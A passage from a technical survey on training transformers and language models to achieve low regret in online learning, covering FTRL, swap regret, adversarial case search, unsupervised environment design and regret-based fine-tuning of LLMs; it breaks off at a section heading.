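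For losses between −1 and 1, FTRL with η = 0.446 has regret of at most 6.9 over 20 rounds. A network whose play always stayed within 2.71% of FTRL's would have regret of at most 8.0, compared with up to 26.7 for uniform play. But 2.71% is an average over normal losses, and the gap may be larger on an unusual sequence. With three actions the reduced model has only 15 parameters, so it should be possible to bound the gap from their values, which is much harder for a deep network.

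The learned η also depends on the length of the training games. If η stays at 0.446 as games get longer, regret against alternating losses grows in proportion to T. The no-regret guarantee therefore requires either a new network for each game length or a step size that falls during the game.

### Results for deeper networks

Park and Ozdaglar trained two- and four-layer transformers, with four attention heads per layer, on the same objective. For testing, they added a different constant to each action's losses in each sequence, so that one action was better on average. Trained networks also played a version of rock–paper–scissors with unequal stakes. The last column gives the most a player could have gained per round, over 20 rounds, by playing one action throughout. This gain is zero in a coarse correlated equilibrium.

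| Policy | Regret after 20 rounds | Gap in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform play | 7.02 | 0.111 |
| One-layer model | not part of this test | 0.083 |
| Two-layer transformer | 4.38 | 0.047 |
| Four-layer transformer | 4.32 | 0.065 |

The deeper networks learned to use past losses. Without the added constants, all policies would have had an expected regret of 3.78, so the advantage over uniform play comes from finding the better action. Uniform play is a weak baseline because follow-the-leader also finds the better action.

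Extra depth made little difference to regret. In the game, the two-layer network had a smaller gap than the four-layer one, but this ranking is uncertain because there were only three training runs. Park and Ozdaglar did not try to match the deeper networks to FTRL, and Theorem 1 does not apply to them.

### Swap regret

Ordinary regret compares the learner with one fixed action. *Swap regret* compares it with the best rule for replacing each action by another, such as "whenever you played A, play C instead". Suppose a learner plays A in two rounds and then B in two rounds, with these losses:

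| Rounds | A | B | C | Learner plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | A |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | B |

The learner loses 1 in total. The best fixed actions, B and C, each lose 2, so the learner's regret is −1. Replacing A with C and keeping B would have reduced its loss to zero, so its swap regret is 1.

When every player's swap regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, their average play approaches a *correlated equilibrium*, in which a player who sees their recommended action cannot gain by choosing a different one. This is stricter than a coarse correlated equilibrium.

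Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour published a standard method for keeping swap regret low in 2007. It runs one ordinary no-regret learner for each of the d actions:

1. Each learner proposes probabilities for the next round, and these form the columns of a matrix P.
2. The player finds probabilities π that satisfy π = Pπ and plays them.
3. When the losses arrive, learner i receives them multiplied by the probability of action i.

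The player's swap regret is at most the sum of the d learners' ordinary regrets. Park and Ozdaglar built a network with the same structure, using one attention head per learner and repeated matrix multiplication to find π. They proved that this network has a stationary point at which every head is entropy FTRL with a step size of order 1/√T.

The training objective differs from the network's swap regret in actual play. During training, each head receives independent, full-scale normal losses. In play, it receives the real losses multiplied by a probability, which averages 1/d over the d actions. Park and Ozdaglar therefore multiplied the learned step size by d before testing.

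After 20 rounds of the same version of rock–paper–scissors, a player could gain 0.063 by replacing one action with another, compared with 0.111 under uniform play and 0.062 under Blum and Mansour's method with entropy FTRL. Without the multiplication by d, the gain was 0.097, so most of the improvement over uniform play came from a correction that was not learned in training. Even with the correction, a player allowed to replace all its actions at once could gain 0.096. The average play was therefore only roughly a correlated equilibrium.

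### Whether the loss or the architecture gives the guarantee

In the one-layer results, the worst-case guarantee comes mainly from the architecture. Once the quadratic terms vanish, the network can respond only to the sum of past losses. If it also treats the actions alike, a single number determines its policy. Training on the regret-loss sets that number's sign and size. With the wrong sign, the network would favour actions that have done badly. The guarantee for loss sequences not seen in training then follows from the classical analysis of FTRL.

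The small architecture also makes the result easy to check. With binary losses on two actions, the backward recursion described earlier gives the exact worst-case regret of any policy that depends only on the sum of past losses.

A deep network's output can depend on the order of past losses and on particular histories, so its architecture does not rule out rare failures. The convergence theorem also gives no guarantee at N = 1.

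Showing that a transformer *can* represent a no-regret policy doesn't close this gap. *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (Anand, Cao and colleagues, 2026) constructs a two-layer transformer that carries out weighted majority, a prediction method that gives more weight to experts who have been right. The network stores the logarithm of each expert's weight in a single vector that it carries from round to round. Attention applies a softmax, which turns the logarithms back into weights and produces the weighted vote. For games of a fixed length T, sufficiently sharp attention keeps the error in each prediction below any chosen ε on every binary history, so the transformer's expected regret is at most εT above that of weighted majority.

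Anand and colleagues also trained a small transformer that can store such a vector, without specifying what it should store. On long simulated sequences, it had lower regret than both similar networks that store a discrete token and two large language models that keep written notes. The guarantee for every history applies only to the network with hand-set parameters, so the evidence for the trained network is its regret on simulated sequences.

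Such tests can show that a network learns from past losses and handles sequences like those in the test, and they can reveal common faults. They do not give an upper bound on a deep network's worst-case regret, however many random sequences they include. Adding sequences designed to defeat another learner, such as the alternating losses that defeat follow-the-leader, does not give one either. A more demanding test would search for sequences on which the trained network itself does badly.

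## Searching for bad cases with a trained adversary

The regret-loss uses loss sequences drawn from a fixed distribution, so it can miss bad cases that rarely come up. For follow-the-leader in the 50-round game, finding the worst sequence by random draws usually takes millions of attempts, but the greedy rule, which gives the loss to whichever action the learner favours, produces it in a single game. Many training methods therefore search for cases where the current network has high regret, train the network on them, and search again, because the updated network has different weaknesses.

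### Gradient ascent on the case itself

If the network's output changes smoothly with the losses it reads, the program can treat a loss sequence as something to optimise:

1. Start from several random sequences.
2. Compute the derivative of regret with respect to every loss, including the effect of each loss on later decisions.
3. Move each sequence a small step in the direction that raises regret, keeping every loss between 0 and 1.
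4. After a set number of steps, keep the sequence with the highest regret.
5. Train the network to lower its regret on that sequence, then return to step 1.

With 20 steps from each of ten starting points, the search takes 200 forward and backward passes for every training step. It can also stop at a local maximum, as it did at 121 in the three-round game.

Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) studied a gradient-based adversary for reinforcement learning in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*. The adversary slightly shifts what a simulated robot observes in each state, using the shifts that most reduce the robot's return, or total reward. The target is therefore worst-case return rather than worst-case regret. On four robots, adversarial training raised the lowest return under six attacks, for example from −213 to 1,079 on HalfCheetah, a running robot.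 But return without an attack fell by 32% to 72%.

In the setting Li and colleagues study, no allowed shift changes the best action, so the same policy is optimal with and without the adversary. The return lost by training with the adversary is therefore a failure of optimisation and isn't required for robustness. They prove only that training approaches a stationary point, and they argue that the strongest adversary creates many poor stationary points where the policy gets stuck. Their method of adjusting the adversary's strength during training consistently did better than training against the strongest adversary.

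### Training a network to generate cases

A generator network turns random noise into a complete case. It learns to produce cases on which the first network does badly, so each new search can use what it learned in earlier ones.

Zuzic, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust Algorithms for Online Allocation Problems Using Adversarial Training*, used a generator to learn an algorithm for selling advertising. Slots arrive one at a time, advertisers with limited budgets bid on each, and the algorithm must assign the slot at once. The measure is the *competitive ratio*, the algorithm's revenue divided by the most it could have earned had it known all the bids in advance. Like regret, this compares the algorithm with hindsight, but as a ratio and without limiting the comparator to one fixed action. Each iteration of training has two steps, and every hundredth iteration adds two more:

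1. The algorithm network takes four training steps. For each, the program draws 100 inputs from a stored list and uses the one with the lowest ratio.
2. The generator takes four training steps to lower the algorithm's ratio.
3. Every 100 iterations, the program draws 100 inputs from the generator and 100 from the list, and adds the worst of the 200 to the list.
4. It then resets the generator to random parameters, so that the next search starts afresh.

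The three-round game shows why the stored list is useful. Suppose the policy and a generator take turns training, each until it stops improving. Against the policy that always plays 1/2, the generator finds 111. Training on 111 alone moves the policy to q = r = 0, where regret on 121 is 1. The generator then switches to 121, the policy moves to q = 1, and regret on 111 rises to 1.5. This cycle can go on forever. If a list contains both strings and each small step trains on the one with higher regret, the policy approaches the minimax policy, q = 0.25 and r = 0.

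Training would still need the list even if the adversary were perfect. The optimal adversary in this game flips a fair coin, and all policies have the same average regret against it, so a network trained against it alone would learn nothing. Zuzic and colleagues make the same point about rock–paper–scissors, where every move is an equally good reply to an opponent who plays at random.

The learned algorithm came close to the best known one, which has an optimal worst-case guarantee. With 25 slots and five advertisers, it earned 17.15 out of a possible 25 on a standard hard distribution, against 17.16 for the best known algorithm. On a distribution designed to defeat greedy selling, it earned 17.76, against 18.01 for the best known algorithm and 15.9 for the greedy one. The gap widened on problems larger than those the network had trained on. With 400 slots and 20 advertisers, it earned 260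 on the second distribution, against 277 for the best known algorithm. We know of no practical way to certify a competitive ratio, so an even worse input may exist.

The researchers also mixed adversarial inputs with inputs resembling real advertising traffic. These are the competitive ratios with five advertisers:

| Training inputs | Realistic traffic | Inputs that defeat greedy selling |
|---|---|---|
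| Realistic only | 0.989 | 0.622 |
| 90% realistic, 10% adversarial | 0.984 | 0.708 |
| Adversarial only | 0.878 | 0.714 |

A small share of adversarial training gave most of the robustness at almost no cost on ordinary inputs.

*Learning to learn from data* (Luedtke, Carone and colleagues, 2020) trains networks as statistical procedures. One network reads a dataset and outputs an estimate, while an adversarial generator chooses the distribution that the data come from. The objective is worst-case risk, which equals worst-case regret if a comparator that knew the distribution would make no error. For estimating the mean of a normal distribution, known to lie in a limited range, from one observation, the learned procedure's largest error was within 5% of the minimax value. In a regression with two almost interchangeable predictors, the learned procedure's largest mean squared error was 23%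 below that of least squares, but in a better-behaved regression it was 8% above.

The generator often collapsed onto a single distribution, and the procedure then did badly on all others. Luedtke and colleagues could often prevent this by penalising the generator whenever its cases were easier than those from a fixed, broad distribution. The penalty failed when the task was to predict yes-or-no outcomes, so they instead ran a fresh search for a bad distribution at each training step, and training took about a week. They tested the trained procedures by searching for bad distributions 300 times with two optimisation methods.

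A follow-up, *Adversarial Monte Carlo Meta-Learning of Optimal Prediction Procedures* (2020), builds known symmetries of optimal procedures into the network so the network does not have to learn them. *Adversarial Meta-Learning of Gamma-Minimax Estimators That Leverage Prior Knowledge* (2020) restricts the adversary to distributions consistent with what the statistician already knows.

### Designing environments for reinforcement learning

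In reinforcement learning, the adversary can choose a whole environment, such as the layout of a maze. Researchers call each environment a *level* and the approach *unsupervised environment design*, or UED. The agent's regret on a level is the return of the best policy for that level minus the agent's own return.

An adversary that only minimises return, which *COvolve* (2026) gives as a simple example of environment design, can propose a maze with no path to the goal. An adversary that maximises regret, the best achievable return minus the policy's return, gains nothing from that maze, because no policy could do better and the regret is zero.

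PAIRED, which Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a generator and two agents. The generator's reward is the second agent's return minus the main agent's (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*). This equals the main agent's regret minus the second agent's, so a level that defeats both agents scores zero even if it is solvable. The generator also tends to produce levels that are too similar to one another.

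Later methods replaced the generator with a buffer of difficult levels. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, describe two of them. Robust prioritised level replay, or PLR⊥, alternates between steps 1 and 2 below, and ACCEL adds step 3:

1. Draw a batch of random levels, estimate the agent's regret on each, and keep the highest-regret levels in the buffer.
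2. Draw levels from the buffer, train the agent on them, and update their regret estimates.
3. Make small random edits to the levels just used for training, estimate regret on the results, and keep the worst.

PLR⊥ can only replay levels that random sampling has already found, whereas ACCEL can move from a bad level to a worse one if small edits lead there.

Larger environments make useful levels harder to find at random. Mead and colleagues used mazes in which a locked door sometimes blocks the only path, so that the agent must first find a key. Most random mazes have another route, so the agent learns nothing about keys from them. Their method, DEGen, again uses a trained generator, but builds only the parts of the maze that come into the agent's view. The generator receives a reward as each part affects the agent, instead of one score for the whole maze. DEGen clearly outperformed the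 buffer methods when training mazes grew from 13 × 13 squares to 17 × 17 and 21 × 21, but training took about four times as long.

### Estimating regret when the best return is unknown

Computing regret on a large level would require knowing its best policy, so these methods estimate regret instead. Most use a value network, which predicts the agent's future return V(sₜ) from its state sₜ at time t.

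- *Positive value loss* (PVL) averages how much better the agent did than the value network predicted, counting any shortfall as zero.
- *Maximum Monte Carlo* (MaxMC) averages Rmax − V(sₜ) over the episode, where Rmax is the highest return that the agent has ever achieved on the level.
- *Maximised negative advantage* (MNA), which Mead and colleagues introduced, measures how far the agent's prospects fell from their peak. At each point it takes the highest value of "reward so far plus predicted future return" over the next few steps and subtracts the value at the end of those steps. It gives zero to any level that the agent has never solved.

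A level with a single decision shows how these estimates can go wrong. The return is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The table shows average scores over many attempts, with MNA's lookahead extending to the end of the level.

| Level | Predicted return | Success rate | True regret | PVL | MaxMC | MNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder than predicted | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.81 |
| Hard, as predicted | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
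| Easier than predicted | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Solvable but never solved | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

PVL and MaxMC rank the third level above the first, although the third level's true regret is far lower. MNA ranks these two correctly, but its score for a hard level drops once the value network learns to predict a low return there. In a longer level, MNA can still detect an episode in which the agent got close to the goal and then failed. None of the three scores distinguishes a level the agent hasn't solved from one that is impossible to solve.

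In the key-and-door mazes, PLR performed extremely poorly with PVL or MaxMC, but with MNA it did better than every other existing method Mead and colleagues tried. *TRACED* (2025) proposes another estimate of regret, which also accounts for the environment's transitions.

Some researchers have stopped estimating regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by *learnability*, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. The score is highest for levels that the agent solves half the time. In the one-decision example, PVL equals this score whenever the value network is accurate. Learnability is useful for choosing practice levels but a poor guide to the worst case, since a solvable level that the agent always fails scores zero.

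### When regret cannot fall

Training can stall even when the adversary uses exact regret, a problem called *regret stagnation*. Suppose two corridors look identical but have their goals at opposite ends, and the agent must choose a direction without turning back. The best policy for each corridor has a return of 1, but no single policy can always reach the goal in both, so every policy has a regret of at least 0.5 in one of them. A third level is a maze with a visible goal, where regret could be zero. Proposing the maze doesn't increase the adversary's objective while regret there is below 0.5, so an agent that fails in the maze 40% of the time may never improve.

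*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) fixes this with a series of games. After the first game, the agent must keep its performance on a chosen set of levels, and the adversary must choose from the rest. In the example, the chosen levels are the corridors, and the second game forces the agent to learn the maze. At equilibrium, the new policy's largest regret on the remaining levels is no higher than before. Repeating the step leads to what the paper calls *Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret*.

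Learnability may not help, because an agent that guesses at random solves each corridor half the time, which gives the corridor the highest possible learnability score. Log-sum-exp reduces the problem without a series of games. With k = 5, a maze with regret 0.4 has 61% as much weight as a corridor with regret 0.5, and still has 14% as much when its regret falls to 0.1.

### A test on misgeneralised goals

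Abdel Sadek and colleagues used minimax regret to address *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. Their agent is a mouse that should find cheese in a maze. If the cheese is almost always in the top-left corner during training, the mouse may learn to go to the corner instead.

They compared maximising average return with minimising worst-case regret, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If a fraction α of training levels distinguishes the true goal from the wrong one, a mouse that pursues the wrong goal loses at most α on average. When α is below the training error ε, that mouse counts as nearly optimal. Minimax regret rules this out because a policy that can see the whole level could have zero regret everywhere, so a policy within ε of the minimax optimum has regret of at most ε on every level and under every distribution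 of levels. The comparison somewhat favours minimax regret because it assumes the same ε for both objectives, and reaching that error on every level is much harder than reaching it on average.

The experiments varied α from 0.001% to 10% in three grid worlds. In the first, the cheese could be away from the corner, and in the second, it could be away from a dish that usually marked it. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Training levels usually had three keys and ten chests, while test levels had ten keys and three chests, so a mouse that had learned to value keys for their own sake would waste time collecting more than it needed. Each final test used 256 distinguishing levels.

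When trained on random levels, the mouse learned the right goal only once α reached about 10% in the corner and chest worlds and 1% in the dish world. In the corner world, every regret-based method succeeded with α at 1%. ACCEL with exact regret, which can be computed in worlds this small, was robust in all three worlds even with α at 0.001%.

ACCEL did worse than random training in the chest world when it had to estimate regret from the highest return seen so far. With few chests, the agent rarely got a high return by chance, so the estimate was too low on the levels that mattered most. ACCEL's edits then filled the buffer with the wrong levels, and its flexibility made the error worse. All the methods relied on a reward that was correct on the rare levels, and designers may not have such a reward for situations they did not foresee.

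### Reaching an equilibrium

PAIRED guarantees that the agent's policy is minimax at a Nash equilibrium, where neither the agent nor the adversary can gain by changing its strategy alone. Let v be the agent's average regret on the adversary's mixture of levels at this equilibrium. The agent's regret cannot exceed v on any level, or the adversary would switch to that level. Every other policy has an average regret of at least v on the same mixture, so its largest regret is at least v and cannot be lower than the agent's.

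*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) points out that training need not reach an equilibrium. The original analysis assumed that the agent chooses from a finite list of deterministic policies. In practice, the agent and the adversary are both neural networks, so the objective is neither convex for the agent nor concave for the adversary, and even local equilibria can be computationally hard to find. Alternating updates may cycle, as they did between 111 and 121.

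Monette and colleagues obtain a convergence guarantee by replacing the generator with an adversary that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of levels. The adversary receives a bonus of α times the entropy of those probabilities. By the dual formula for log-sum-exp, the objective under the best adversary becomes the log-sum-exp of the levels' regrets with k = 1/α, apart from the effect of a small minimum probability on each level. Training is therefore close to gradient descent on a smooth surrogate, except that the adversary updates its probabilities gradually instead of recomputing them. If the adversary learns much faster than the agent, at least one policy visited during training is nearly stationary. The number of steps needed grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the permitted size of the gradient.

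This guarantee covers only the levels on the list, and a stationary policy may not be the best policy. The program also has to estimate regret on every listed level at each iteration. Most of the experiments used a version that replaces low-scoring levels with new ones, and the theorem does not cover this version. In small mazes where regret was computed exactly, it was clearly the most robust method on the hardest solvable levels.

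Luedtke and colleagues have a stronger result for convex risks, similar to the one for subgradient descent on regret. If each step searches for the worst distribution and the set of procedures is unrestricted, the worst-case risk of the best procedure visited in K steps approaches the minimax risk at a rate of log K/√K. Like the guarantee for subgradient descent, this one doesn't hold when the procedure is a neural network.

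### Freezing the adversary

In *World Models as Adversaries*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) train an adversary and then a planner for self-driving cars, rather than alternating updates between the two. They start with a network that predicts how traffic will move and train it to make one or two nearby vehicles cause trouble for an existing planner. They then freeze this adversary and train a copy of the planner against it.

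Regret here is the old planner's score minus the new planner's score under the same attack. Computing it requires no estimate of the best possible score, but zero regret only means the new planner matches the old one. As in group DRO, the subtraction affects training only through the weights. For each traffic scene, CVaR gives more weight to whichever of the one-vehicle and two-vehicle attacks causes higher regret. A penalty keeps the new planner's behaviour in normal traffic close to the old planner's.

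The table compares ways of training on a set of hard driving scenarios, where the original planner scored 77.45.

| Training | Score | Relative computing time | Runs that stayed stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner and adversary updated in alternation | 78.30 | 2.35 | 2 of 3 |
| Alternation, then a frozen adversary | 79.30 | 1.45 | 3 of 3 |
| Adversary first, then planner | 80.05 | 1.00 | 3 of 3 |

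Without CVaR, the score was 77.40, so the improvement depended on the extra weight CVaR gives to high-regret attacks. On a separate benchmark of rare interactions, the score rose from 34.89 to 40.70.

A frozen adversary exploits the old planner's weaknesses and may miss new ones that training creates. When Nie and colleagues tested both planners in traffic controlled by a held-out adversary, the new planner's score fell by 3.14 points, compared with 4.15 for the old one. The smaller drop is encouraging, but the held-out adversary came from the same method, and the researchers offer no formal safety guarantee.

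### Cost and coverage compared with weighted sampling

The regret-loss needs no second network and no search. Its sampling distribution stays fixed, so a falling loss means the network is improving on the surrogate. With a learning adversary, the loss may rise because the adversary has improved or fall because it has collapsed, so judging the network requires a separate search. The extra computation needed for adversarial training varies widely. Zuzic and colleagues ran all their experiments on one desktop PC, while Luedtke and colleagues used more than 10,000 GPU-hours, including the searches that tested their final procedures.

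A search covers more than random sampling if it can reach bad cases through a series of gradually worse ones. What it finds also depends on how the adversary chooses its moves. Against FTRL in the 100-round example, the greedy rule that finds the worst case for follow-the-leader causes only about half as much regret as another simple sequence. Neither a search nor random sampling is likely to find a fault that appears only after one particular 25-round history, because nearby histories give no sign of it.

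Each regret-loss group can combine the two approaches, with half its sequences coming from a search and the other half drawn at random. For a fixed network, the surrogate still approaches the true worst case as N and k grow, because the random half eventually includes near-worst sequences. At practical group sizes, the search can supply bad sequences that random draws would almost always miss.

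## Lowering the regret of large language models

A language model can play the same games as the small networks described so far, but it receives past losses and gives its decisions as text. Park and colleagues developed the regret-loss partly because GPT-4, which usually did well in these games, failed on two simple kinds of loss sequence.

### Where GPT-4 failed

Park and colleagues tested GPT-4 by showing it all past losses in every round and having it assign a probability to each action. The prompt did not mention regret or suggest a method. GPT-4's regret mostly grew more slowly than the number of rounds on random losses, on losses that followed a trend and in repeated games. It also did well on the alternating losses that defeat follow-the-leader, because it predicted the next loss from the pattern.

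Two less predictable sequences caused trouble:

- *Noisy alternating losses.* In round t, one action loses a random amount between 9 and 10. The other loses 25/t, or 10 if that is smaller. The two actions swap roles every round.
- *Adaptive losses.* Only the action that GPT-4 favours has a loss, of 10, as in the adaptive test described earlier.

Adaptive losses cause high regret in a model that firmly prefers one action each round. Suppose the model always puts probability 0.8 on whichever of two actions it prefers, and that action then loses 10 while the other loses 0, so the model's expected loss is 8 per round. The two actions together lose 10 per round, so the better one loses at most 5 on average, and regret grows by at least 3 per round.

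Park and colleagues ran each test 20 times and could not reject the hypothesis that regret grew linearly, for either GPT-4 or the newer GPT-4 Turbo. Regret may still have grown more slowly than that, since a test on a finite game can miss slow improvement.

GPT-4's regret also depended on the format of the history. In one 500-round game, the losses alternated for a while and then fell on the same action until the end. GPT-4 had negative regret when it saw every past loss, but much higher regret than FTRL when it saw only each action's total loss. FTRL needs only the totals, so GPT-4's success depended on patterns that are lost in the totals.

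### Measurements of current models

Park and Ozdaglar wrote in July 2026 that regret minimisation remained unsolved for current language models, but the studies they cite date from 2024 and 2025. In newer measurements, the result depends heavily on whether the model reasons before answering and on how the task is worded.

*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) measures regret against the best decision under the true probabilities, and splits it into a part due to wrong beliefs and a part due to choosing badly given those beliefs. On a synthetic task with three features, GPT-5.5 had a normalised regret of 0.029 without reasoning, of which 0.022 came from bad choices. With medium reasoning, the total fell to 0.005, and bad choices contributed almost nothing. With five features, reasoning lowered regret only from 0.034 to 0.021, because the errors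 in belief remained.

*Explore or Confirm?* (2026) tested how models allocate noisy measurements when reasoning is off or minimal. Gemini 2.5 Flash devoted about 95% of its usable measurements to re-testing, compared with 46% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 18% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The prompt did not mention measurement error, so the models had to work out whether repeating a test was worthwhile.

The wording of a task can affect a language model's regret more than the rewards do. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) gave the arms of a bandit problem helpful or misleading names. With five arms, Qwen3-32B's normalised regret by turn 9 was 0.06 with helpful names and 0.97 with misleading ones, and it tried only 1.1 arms on average in both cases. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, misleading names raised regret from 0.09 to 0.60. An adversary facing a language model can therefore choose the task's description as well as the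 losses, and a search over loss sequences alone would miss these failures.

None of the three studies used losses chosen to make the model fail, so they do not show whether current models would still fail on the two sequences where GPT-4 failed.

### Obstacles to using the regret-loss

The small transformers trained on the regret-loss output probabilities directly, so a program could differentiate regret with respect to their parameters. A language model samples its answer one token at a time. A small change in the parameters changes the chance of each token but usually leaves the sampled text, and hence its regret, unchanged. The *expected* regret still has a gradient:

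∇E[R] = E[R ∇ log p(text)],

where p(text) is the probability that the model writes everything it wrote during the game. This is the basis of policy-gradient methods. The program can estimate the expectation by sampling, but the estimates are noisy.

Sampling also makes the regret-loss weights noisy. Suppose regret averages 5 on every loss sequence, but is either 0 or 10 on any single attempt, depending on which tokens the model samples. Weighting high regret more heavily would then give more weight to unlucky attempts, even though all the sequences are equally hard. Averaging regret over several attempts at each sequence reduces this problem but multiplies the computation required.

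Training a large language model to lower its regret is expensive. The model has to write an answer in every round, and each new prompt contains the whole history, so the amount of text to process grows with the square of the number of rounds. *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents* (Park, Chen et al., 2025) estimates that a full training run for GPT-4o mini costs about 0.5T² dollars, where T is the number of rounds per game. That is roughly $310 for games of 25 rounds and $5,000 for games of 100. Each run covers 5,000 attempts, about as many sequences as ten training batches for the small transformers.

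The comparator is also hard to compute outside constructed tasks, because it depends on the losses of actions that were not taken. A program that generates the losses can calculate them for every action, but a purchasing agent that picks one supplier usually never learns how the others would have performed.

### Fine-tuning on the best attempts

Park, Chen and colleagues avoid differentiating regret by using it only to choose training examples. Their method, *Iterative Regret-Minimization Fine-Tuning*, repeats these steps:

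1. Generate a set of decision problems, each with its own rewards.
2. Let the model attempt each problem several times, sampling its text at random.
3. Compute the regret of every attempt.
4. For each problem, keep the attempts with the lowest regret. In the experiments this was always a single attempt.
5. Fine-tune the model to reproduce the text of those attempts, including the reasoning.

The open-weight models Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-2-9b and Qwen3-8B had three iterations of 100 problems, with ten attempts at each problem. GPT-4o mini had five iterations of 200 problems, with five attempts at each. OpenAI does not release GPT-4o mini's weights, but the method needs only example texts, which OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts.

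The table shows results when the model sees every action's reward. Each game had three actions, with rewards between 0 and 10. Gemma was trained on games of 25 rounds and tested on games of 50, while GPT-4o mini was trained on games of 15 rounds and tested on games of 25.

| Model and type of reward | Average regret before | After | FTRL | Largest regret before | After | FTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
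| Gemma, Gaussian | 20.6 | 20.5 | 28.0 | 137 | 93 | 50 |
| Gemma, uniform | 28.5 | 12.1 | 38.9 | 227 | 122 | 55 |
| Gemma, sine wave | 18.0 | 13.3 | 12.3 | 187 | 140 | 54 |
| GPT-4o mini, Gaussian | 27.4 | 25.6 | 27.2 | 57.4 | 53.3 | 39.6 |
| GPT-4o mini, uniform | 22.3 | 17.1 | 24.2 | 70.8 | 39.7 | 39.2 |
| GPT-4o mini, sine wave | 11.2 | 9.8 | 11.3 | 40.6 | 39.6 | 38.1 |

Training lowered both average and maximum regret in every row, though sometimes only slightly. The trained models had lower average regret than FTRL in five of the six rows, but FTRL had the lowest maximum in all six. The maxima come from randomly generated games, so the true worst-case regret may be much higher.

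The evidence is weaker for bandit problems, where the model sees only the reward of the action it took. The largest regret fell from 195 to 172 for Gemma, from 228 to 187 for Qwen3-8B and from 173 to 144 for GPT-4o mini. A test of whether training had shifted the whole distribution of regrets downwards gave p-values of 0.28, 0.28 and 0.089, so none of these shifts was significant at the 5% level.

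The answer format also mattered. When Gemma had to write out probabilities, they stayed close to uniform and training did not help. Park, Chen and colleagues therefore had the open-weight models name an action instead. For the full-information games, they calculated the policy from the probabilities of the possible action tokens.

### Selecting the best attempts instead of the worst sequences

Iterative fine-tuning keeps the best of several attempts at each problem, whereas the regret-loss gives the most weight to the loss sequences on which the network does worst. Every problem contributes one example, whether its regret is 2 or 200. If nine attempts out of ten go well and the tenth has very high regret, the tenth does not enter the training data. Training this way therefore gives no reason to expect low worst-case regret, even if the largest regret in a test happens to fall.

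The comparator also does not affect which attempt is selected when each action's rewards are the same across all attempts at a problem. The best fixed action is then the same for every attempt, so the attempt with the lowest regret is the one with the highest total reward. Park, Chen and colleagues point this out for bandits with stable rewards, but it also holds for any fixed reward sequence. The comparator would matter if the training program compared regret across problems, for example to sample hard problems more often.

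Selecting the best attempt can also favour attempts that were merely lucky. Park, Chen and colleagues prove that a single layer of linear attention learns FTRL if it is trained to imitate the fixed decision that turns out best over the whole game. The setting resembles that of the earlier theorem on linear attention, with decisions in a ball of radius ρ and normally distributed rewards. The network receives only past rewards, so its best linear prediction of that decision is their sum times about ρ/√(Td), which again gives FTRL after projection.

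They present this as the limit of their method with unlimited attempts, but the limit is different. With enough random attempts, the lowest regret belongs to one that happens to choose well in *every round*, which beats any fixed decision. The three-round game shows the consequences when a fair coin decides the losses:

- A network that imitates the best fixed action learns to play each action with the probability that it will finish ahead. This is the minimax policy, with a worst-case regret of 0.75.
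- A network that imitates the luckiest attempt finds no pattern, because the next coin flip does not depend on earlier ones. It plays 1/2 in every round and has a worst-case regret of 1.5.

In most of the language-model experiments, some actions had higher average rewards than others throughout a game. Past rewards therefore helped to predict which actions would do well, so a model could learn a useful strategy by imitating the best attempt.

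### Regret as a reward

Reinforcement learning uses bad attempts as well as good ones. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained language models on their own reasoning to maximise the task's reward rather than minimise regret. The models explored more after training, and the gap between their reasoning and their actions narrowed.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, turned regret itself into a reward. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on bandit games of 50 rounds, using PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm. The reward for choosing an arm is

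1 − (best arm's mean − chosen arm's mean) / (best arm's mean − worst arm's mean).

The reward for choosing an arm is scaled from 0 for the worst arm to 1 for the best, so arms with means of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 give rewards of 0, 0.43 and 1. Because the reward depends on the arm's true mean instead of a random payout, one unlucky draw doesn't make a good choice look bad. This reward made training more efficient when payouts varied a lot.

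For a single bandit problem, this reward is maximised by the same policy as the ordinary payout, because the best and worst means are constants. Across many problems, dividing by the gap between those means changes the objective. A bandit whose arms differ by 0.1 gets as much weight as one whose arms differ by 1, even though a mistake in the second loses ten times as much of the ordinary payout.

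Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for matching UCB, a classical bandit algorithm that adds a bonus to the average reward of rarely tried arms. This reward gave the most consistent improvement. The trained models' average regret was comparable to UCB's, and their skills carried over to games six times as long.

The trained models had lower average regret, but they were more likely than the originals to abandon the best arm after a few disappointing payouts and never return to it. Some models trained to imitate UCB had lower average regret than UCB itself because they explored less. Chen and colleagues conclude that average regret is not enough to judge such agents. Dividing by the gap between arms does not address this problem, because the training objective is still an average over random games and the model's random choices.

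### Making a next-token predictor low-regret

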